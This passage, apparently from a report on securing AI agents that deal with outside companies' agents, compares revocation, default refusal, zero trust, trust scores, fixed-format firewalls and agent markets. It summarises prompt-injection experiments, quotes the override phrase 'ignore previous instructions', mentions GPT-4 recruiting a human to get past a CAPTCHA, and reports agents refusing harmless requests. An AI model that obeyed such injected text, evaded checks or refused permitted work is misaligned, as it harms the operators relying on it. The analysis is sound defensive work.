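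Revocation is harder to enforce when the gateway can't check for it, for instance because the service that holds the revocation list is down. King and colleagues recommend rejecting the credential where security is most important. For lower-risk uses, they let the operator accept it, record the decision and check later. But an attacker can cause the outage to get a revoked credential accepted. Ellison describes an early design in which an adversary could prevent a revocation by blocking delivery of the new list. The standards group therefore ruled that software must not accept a certificate that depends on a revocation list unless it has a valid list.

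An operator that refuses by default should normally also refuse a contact when it can't tell whether the approval still covers it. But one outage could then cut off every supplier at once. The manufacturer might make an exception for questions about its opening hours, where a mistake would do little harm, but not for competing bids.

Revocation takes time even when everything works. *VERA* estimates how many operations an agent can still perform after someone revokes its authority:

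v × (TTL + δ)

In *VERA* (2026), an agent can perform at most v × (TTL + δ) operations after its approval is revoked, where v is the rate of operations, TTL is how long a stored permission remains valid, and δ is how long news of the revocation takes to spread. If the sales agent makes two requests a minute, the gateway refreshes its records every hour and the news takes five minutes to arrive, the agent can make up to 2 × (60 + 5) = 130 more requests. Refreshing every five minutes cuts this to 20. Ellison suggests setting the interval by asking how long an issuer is willing to let others act on a statement it knows to be false.

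An operator with several gateways can't assume that revocation is complete when one of them confirms receipt. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) gives an example of eight gateways with stored permissions, four of which keep the old authority and can still change files and databases. In its tests, 145 actions took effect after the cut-off when the revocation failed to reach some gateways, and none did when delivery was normal. The manufacturer should therefore check that each gateway refuses the sales agent.

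When one link in a chain of approvals is revoked, *VERA* removes authority only from agents that no longer have any valid path to the original grant. Suppose a bearing supplier and a steel supplier have both passed a limited permission to the freight agent, and the manufacturer revokes the bearing supplier's link. The freight agent keeps the permission it received from the steel supplier. This is sensible if the manufacturer merely ended its business with the bearing supplier. If the freight agent caused the problem, the manufacturer has to revoke both suppliers' links.

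### Whether removing a SAGA rule ends a token

Suppose the manufacturer uses SAGA and removes the sales agent from the purchasing agent's contact policy while the sales agent still has a token. Syros and colleagues imply in one passage that removal ends the token. They write that a token works only until it expires, it reaches its request limit, the caller's owner deactivates the caller, or the receiving agent's owner removes the caller from the contact list. Elsewhere they write that blocking a malicious agent prevents it from obtaining new one-time keys, but they don't mention the tokens it already has.

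The protocol's steps fit the second account. The manufacturer changes the policy at the Provider, but the purchasing agent's software checks only the token's holder, expiry and remaining requests. Under the protocol as written, removing the rule therefore doesn't invalidate the token.

A removed agent may be able to make more requests than one token allows. The Provider hands out one key at a time, but the published steps don't require a caller to use a key before asking for the next. The purchasing agent also doesn't check the policy when a caller exchanges a key for a token. With 15 keys and 20 requests per token, the sales agent could collect every key before its removal and still make 300 requests afterwards, if the manufacturer left those keys active. Syros and colleagues report no test of this case, and an implementation might prevent it.

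This is fairly simple to fix because the purchasing agent's software keeps a copy of each token it issues. When the manufacturer removes the sales agent, the software could delete that agent's tokens and refuse its unused keys. It could also check a local list of blocked agents before answering any request.

### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking an approval stops future access but can't take back what the sales agent has already learned. If the purchasing agent disclosed a competitor's bid on Monday, the supplier still has it after a revocation on Tuesday and may have sent it to the haulage firm. A contract can require both companies to delete the information, but the manufacturer would struggle to confirm that they had. Even a short approval can lead to a lasting disclosure, so the approver should consider what the agent could learn in a single conversation.

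*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) examines whether a task can still take effect after the authority it began under is withdrawn. For example, the purchasing agent might have accepted and queued a request to change a delivery before the revocation. If the software checks permission only when a request arrives, the change will still go through, so it should check again just before the change takes effect. The manufacturer should also close any web address it gave the supplier for later updates.

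The supplier's text may remain in the purchasing agent's memory too. Shi and colleagues describe how an agent adds the result of each action to the information it uses to make its next plan. Suppose the sales agent wrote that the freight agent handles all questions about deliveries, and the purchasing agent saved this as a fact. After the manufacturer revokes both approvals, the purchasing agent may still try to contact the freight agent. A rule on outgoing calls could block that attempt, but it wouldn't correct a false claim about bearing prices saved from the same conversation.

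The manufacturer could label each saved item with its source and, when it revokes the approval, delete everything that came from the sales agent. Deletion becomes difficult once the purchasing agent has combined the supplier's claims with other information in a summary. Restoring an older copy of the memory would remove the summary, but also everything useful the purchasing agent had learned since that copy was made.

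## What isolation costs, what it leaves unsolved, and the alternatives

The first argument against default refusal is that it keeps out harmless agents. In the vetting example, the approver turned away 49 of them along with 18 hostile ones. Many other harmless agents never apply because they would have to wait.

### What an operator loses

Suppose sellers' prices for a bearing are spread evenly between €1.60 and €2.00, and each seller sets its price independently. If n sellers quote, the lowest price is on average 1.60 + 0.40/(n + 1) euros. The table shows what the manufacturer would save on an order of 4,000 bearings if one more seller could quote.

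| Sellers quoting | Average lowest price | Saving from one more seller |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | €1.70 | €80 |
| 9 | €1.64 | €15 |
| 19 | €1.62 | €4 |
| 39 | €1.61 | €1 |

A company with a long list of approved suppliers loses little by refusing all others, but a new company, or one that needs an unusual part, may lose a lot.

Some deals are too small to justify any approval. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two travellers whose agents both want the same holiday accommodation. One agent gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user wants more. The travellers are strangers and will probably never deal with each other again. If each had to approve the other's agent first, the effort would outweigh the benefit of the deal.

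Approval also favours large, known firms, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose vetting a supplier takes two hours of a manager's time at €60 an hour. A small firm that would save the manufacturer €100 a year isn't worth the €120 check, however honest it is, while a firm that would save €5,000 gets vetted first. A new firm also lacks the trading record that an approver looks for. If most buyers require one, the firm can't get the first customer that would help it win a second. This harm doesn't fall on any single buyer, and no buyer could remove it alone. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that the openness of agent economies results from many people's choices and that no single actor controls it.

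A strict rule can reduce security if staff avoid it by using personal agents. Suppose a strict rule would stop 95% of risky contacts and a looser one 80% if everyone obeyed. If staff bypass the strict rule for a fifth of their contacts and never bypass the looser one, the strict rule stops only 0.8 × 95% = 76%. The manufacturer also has no log of the contacts that bypassed the rule.

These losses are hard to estimate today because accounts of how much agents work across company boundaries conflict. In *Your agents are leaving the building* (Grannis, 2026), members of Google Cloud's technology office say that companies' agents already work with those of partners and suppliers, and one calls this a basic operational expectation. They give no figures, and Google Cloud sells the software involved. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, most agents do not yet move freely between companies,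 and many remain narrow and supervised. The piece predicts that this will change, because a contained agent is of limited use and manually reviewing every action would defeat much of the purpose of using agents.

If that is right, operators who refuse external agents by default give up fairly little now, but they will give up more as more suppliers have agents worth connecting to. However, admitting unknown agents too early could lead to more isolation later. The Cipher Brief piece warns that one prominent failure could freeze security reviews and stall connections across the market.

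### The security tax

Instead of isolating its agents, an operator could try making them more suspicious. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, one of which managed the project. Once the agents had started work, the researchers sent one of them an instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. The instruction usually had to spread through other agents to reach the one that controlled the robot. The researchers ran each of 12 versions of the instruction three times, for a total of 36 runs per combination of model and defence.

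One kind of defence tested was to give each agent safety instructions to beware of suspicious messages. The other was a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled a malicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to some address. Each kind had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the message from spreading.

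Peigné and colleagues measured cooperation by sending agents odd but harmless requests, with 180 trials for each combination. The table gives averages over five OpenAI models, the newest from August 2024.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
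| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

On the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, active safety instructions prevented every explosion but reduced acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%. On GPT-3.5, the same type of instructions lowered the share of runs without an explosion from 86.1% to 66.7%. Vaccines did not measurably reduce acceptance of harmless requests on average, and the active vaccine gave the best protection. The "tax" therefore seems to depend heavily on the defence. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) applies the term to coordination controls and monitoring in general, which goes beyond what this experiment tested.

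The models are old, the attacks were simple, and Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of useful cooperation. They also did not test any form of isolation. Their results are still relevant to isolation, because an enquiry from an unknown supplier is often the kind of odd but harmless request that the over-cautious agents refused. Default refusal rejects all such enquiries from unapproved outsiders, but it does so at a gateway, so internal agents can keep cooperating with one another. An operator that admits strangers and relies on safety instructions may lose some of that internal cooperation. Avoiding that loss is a real advantage of isolation, unless vaccines work as well on current models as they did on the models tested.

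### Two harmless answers and one salary

Approving an external agent doesn't stop it from combining permitted answers to work out confidential information. In Ko and colleagues' payroll example, a contractor works out one person's pay from two permitted questions. The payroll agent may release only statistical summaries, which include the highest salary in the research department. The human-resources agent may never reveal a salary, but it may name the department's highest-paid person. Both internal agents could follow their rules and still give the contractor's approved agent both answers.

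Ko and colleagues point out that hiding the salary table from outsiders doesn't help either. The contractor might not need a second agent. If the payroll agent reports that five researchers earn €90,000 on average, and a month later that six earn €95,000 on average, the new researcher earns 6 × 95,000 − 5 × 90,000 = €120,000, assuming nobody else's pay has changed.

Default refusal reduces the number of parties that can ask such questions, but this contractor has permission to ask all of them. Two approved outsiders could also ask one question each and compare answers. Ko and colleagues suggest a firewall that reads whole conversations, tracks the people, figures and confidential categories mentioned in them, and intervenes when a new answer combined with earlier ones would break a rule. They offer this only as a possible direction and report no test of it. In the meantime, an approver could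 consider everything an outsider might learn from all the internal agents combined, instead of judging each permission alone.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, studied a wider version of the problem, which they call context-fragmented violations. Each action looks acceptable given what the acting agent's own department knows, but the sequence of actions breaks one of the organisation's rules. In their main example, which involves no request from an outsider, a research agent records that it has fixed a bug in "Titan". A marketing agent reads the record and mentions the fix in an email to customers, unaware that Titan is the code name of a secret project.

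Wu and Gong argue that no check confined to one department can reliably catch this. The marketing department sees the same facts whether or not Titan is secret, so its check must give the same result in both cases. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it also applies to human approvers, so the head of purchasing can't protect a secret that only the research department knows about.

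One benchmark has 200 scenarios with 17 agents in seven departments. In 160 of the scenarios, the natural course of action breaks a rule, and the other 40 are legitimate cases that look similar. Each agent knew only its own department's policies. All eight models tested broke rules, from 13.8% of the risky cases for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4 broke them in 83.8%. The risky cases were designed to hide the decisive fact, so these rates don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

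Wu and Gong also had GPT-5.4 judge single actions without information from other departments. The model blocked none of the legitimate cases but missed 26% of the violations, including all 20 in which someone could infer restricted information from signals that seemed harmless.

Wu and Gong's own system, Distributed Sentinel, puts a small program beside each agent. When data leaves a department, the program attaches a signed label that records where the data came from and what restrictions apply. Before the marketing agent sends its email, its program queries the research department's program about whether information from that source may leave the company, and receives only a yes or a no. The system caught 96% of the violations. When Wu and Gong applied it to the eight models' own decisions, it cut the models' violation rates to between 3.1% and 6.2%.

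Judging by the reported scores, it also blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate cases, although the 24 professionals who reviewed a sample of its decisions expected it to block less than 2% of legitimate operations. The difference may arise because Wu and Gong wrote the legitimate cases to resemble violations. They designed both the benchmark and the system, and some rules in their published code closely match the benchmark's categories of attack. All the agents belong to one company, and Wu and Gong assume that nobody has hijacked any of them. To use the system with the bearing supplier, the manufacturer would need the supplier to run the program and answer its questions honestly.

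### Checking every request

Supporters of zero trust would say that the manufacturer is guarding the wrong thing. In their survey *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that perimeter defences implicitly trust whatever is inside, so an attacker who gets in can move from one agent to the next. They add that models' abilities change too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary. Their example is a safety test in which GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software, by recruiting a human worker to help.

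One alternative to isolation is to verify every request, whoever sends it. Software checks the caller's identity and the request's content, grants only the access the task needs, and then monitors for unusual behaviour. An operator could combine these checks with an allowlist, or drop the allowlist and serve an unknown supplier immediately.

Without an allowlist, security depends heavily on how well the software can judge individual requests. Liu and colleagues propose formal verification, which proves that an input or output satisfies an exact rule. That is feasible for a payment limit, but it is hard to see what the rule would be for a paragraph of sales talk. Attacks can also look like ordinary business. *WeClawArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that belong to different users, includes attacks on a negotiating agent through market references, policy notes and supporting evidence. GPT-5.4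 missed 26% of the violations in Wu and Gong's test, which suggests that software may miss attacks from outside agents too, although those violations happened inside one company.

### Trust scores that rise with conduct

An approver decides mostly from documents, before the agent has done anything. Ko and colleagues propose also using the agent's conduct as evidence. Each agent would keep a "trust ledger", a learned model that scores other agents on their errors, their rule violations and the consistency of their messages. Agents with low scores would be quarantined or lose influence, while those with high scores would get priority or even temporarily lead a team. Agents would also exchange signed summaries of their scores, so a newcomer could show a record without revealing private logs.

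This would let an unknown supplier gain admission regardless of its size. It might also detect an approved agent that was slowly getting worse, which a one-off approval would miss. But Ko and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and an attacker can earn a good record cheaply. Suppose every honest quotation earns one point, and a supplier with 50 points can have its invoices paid automatically. An attacker's agent could send 50 honest quotations for a few euros, then send a false invoice for €7,200 when its score was highest.

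An agent generally benefits from betrayal when the gain is worth more than the effort of building its record plus the future honest trade it gives up. An operator can reduce the temptation by limiting what an agent with a good score is allowed to do. The operator also has to decide how to treat newcomers, because a banned agent can return under a new name. If every newcomer starts with no privileges, honest ones have to wait, much as they would if the operator refused strangers by default. Signed summaries of their past behavior could shorten the wait, but an attacker's agents could vouch for one another.

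### Messages in a fixed format

The manufacturer could also let unapproved outside agents make contact but prevent them from sending free text to its own agents. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, built a system that does this in three stages. A language model reads the outside agent's message and fills in a form. Ordinary software then removes any field that isn't on a fixed list and any value of the wrong type. Finally, the software replaces names with labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" becomes "hotel_3".

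For a bearing offer, the form might contain a part number from the manufacturer's catalogue, a price, a quantity and a delivery date. A hidden request for salaries would not get through because the form has no field for it. The request might still mislead the model that fills in the form, but that model can only pass on a form with different valid values.

A separate filter limits what the operator's agent can reveal by making private data less precise before the agent sees it. For example, it replaces a home address with "the Paris area" and an exact age with "adult". The filter never reads the outsider's messages, so the outsider can't influence it.

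Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the two filters together on 864 attacks in conversations about travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5, attempts to extract private data succeeded 84.7% of the time without the filters and 10.2% with them. The success rate of attempts to manipulate the agent's actions fell from 60.4% to 3.4%. The filters did little harm to useful work. In the travel tests under privacy attacks, GPT-5 covered 95.6% of the required parts of the task with the filters and 96.6% without them. Coverage rose from 83.1% to 96.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 90.5% to 86.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

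They also tried a simpler filter that either passed each item of private data whole or blocked it. On part of the travel tests, that filter let 67.3% of the privacy attacks succeed, compared with 5.5% for theirs. Much of the data was useful for the task, so the simpler filter let it through in full detail.

The main weakness is that a stranger can still lie within the format, for example by entering a false price or delivery date. Removing the pushy sales talk may also remove a clue that something is wrong. Abdelnabi and colleagues reply that this kind of fraud is much older than AI agents, and that commerce already deals with it through verification, legal liability and reputation. That is fair, but an operator can use those remedies only if it can identify the seller, and approval is one way to do that. About three quarters of the manipulation attempts that still succeeded were valid offers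 of things the user didn't need.

The combined-answer problem also returns, because a region, a rare allergy and a family's size may together identify someone even if each is harmless alone. The method suits tasks that fit on a form, but if two companies' agents had to design a new bearing together, they would need free text for most of what they had to say.

### Markets with a controlled degree of openness

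Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, look beyond a single operator. They describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. They treat its permeability, meaning how much it and the ordinary economy affect each other, as the main thing to design, and they consider a completely sealed market useless.

One way to limit financial losses from dealing with outside agents is to give agents their own currency and regulate its exchange for ordinary money, perhaps with human oversight. Suppose a trade association ran a bearings market that used such a currency, and a manufacturer's purchasing agent held €8,000 of credit there. The agent could deal with any member, and if it couldn't borrow or reach other accounts, no member could take more than €8,000 from it. The limit would not protect confidential information.

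Some separation is worth keeping because agents trade faster than people can intervene. Tomašev and colleagues point to the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden market collapse, and warn that a crisis among agents could spread in the same way. A single manufacturer that refuses outside agents by default does little to reduce that danger.

Their proposal is a framework for designing markets, and they concede that nobody can guarantee complete separation. The manufacturer also couldn't create such a market alone. An organiser would have to run it and decide who could join, which would move part of the approval problem to the organiser. Open trade among agents may also be unfair. Tomašev and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, so a small firm with a weak agent could gain admission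 and still do badly.

### Where the policies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes down to four quantities. Let h be the share of strangers that are hostile, q the chance that a hostile request gets past the checks, L the loss when it does, and b the benefit from dealing with an honest stranger. Contact with strangers is worthwhile on average if

(1 − h) × b > h × q × L

Default refusal lowers h by admitting only approved agents, but gives up b for all others. Trust scores are meant to lower h among the agents that can do serious damage. Checks on each request and fixed formats lower q, and a market with limited credit lowers L. An operator can combine these measures.

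When nine suppliers already quote on a price enquiry, one more quote is worth about €15. If 2% of strangers are hostile, the expected gain from admitting one is 0.98 × 15 = €14.70. If a false offer can waste at most €50 of staff time, the expected loss is at most 0.02 × 50 = €1, even if the checks miss every attack, so the manufacturer should take the enquiry.

That result depends on what the receiving agent can reach. If it holds competing bids and a leak would cost €5,000, the right side becomes 100q, and the checks must stop more than 85% of attacks to make contact worthwhile. With the 26% miss rate from Wu and Gong's test, the expected loss would be €26, so refusing contact would be better. All the other inputs are invented, but the example shows how two sensible operators could choose opposite policies for the same outside agents.

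### A price enquiry and a payment change

The table compares how the policies handle two cases. In the first, an unknown supplier sends an offer. In the second, an attacker has hijacked an approved supplier's agent, and a message asks the manufacturer to pay that supplier at a new bank account.

| Policy | Offer from an unknown supplier | False change of bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Default refusal | Waits for a person's approval | Fails if the approval covers only quotations |
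| Open contact with checks | Gets an answer at once, but a hidden attack may get through | May succeed, because the caller and format are valid |
| Trust scores | Gets a limited hearing | May succeed easily, because the supplier has a good record |
| Fixed format | Gets an answer without any free text reaching the agent | Succeeds if the form has a field for account numbers |
| Agent market | Gets an answer if the supplier is a member | Fails if the market pays only registered accounts |

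For price enquiries, having a separate agent handle replies in a fixed format looks better than refusing strangers by default. The manufacturer would see every stranger's price and could vet only a supplier whose offer was good enough to accept. If 40 unknown suppliers replied and one had the best offer, the head of purchasing would spend two hours on vetting instead of 80. Small firms would also have a better chance, because the manufacturer would see their offers before deciding whether to vet them. It would still have to vet the winning supplier before ordering, since the price might be false.

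A stranger has no honest reason to change another company's bank details, so the manufacturer loses nothing by refusing strangers here. Approved suppliers are the harder case. Suppose automatic processing saves €20 of staff time per change, 2% of such requests are fraudulent, and a successful fraud costs €7,200. Automation is then worthwhile only if the checks stop more than about 86% of the frauds. Checking the message alone is unlikely to stop that many, since a competent attacker would send a request that looks ordinary.

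Ben McCormack, one of Grannis's colleagues, recommends requiring a user's confirmation before high-risk actions. That helps only if the user also checks the supplier's new account number by calling the supplier on a known phone number.
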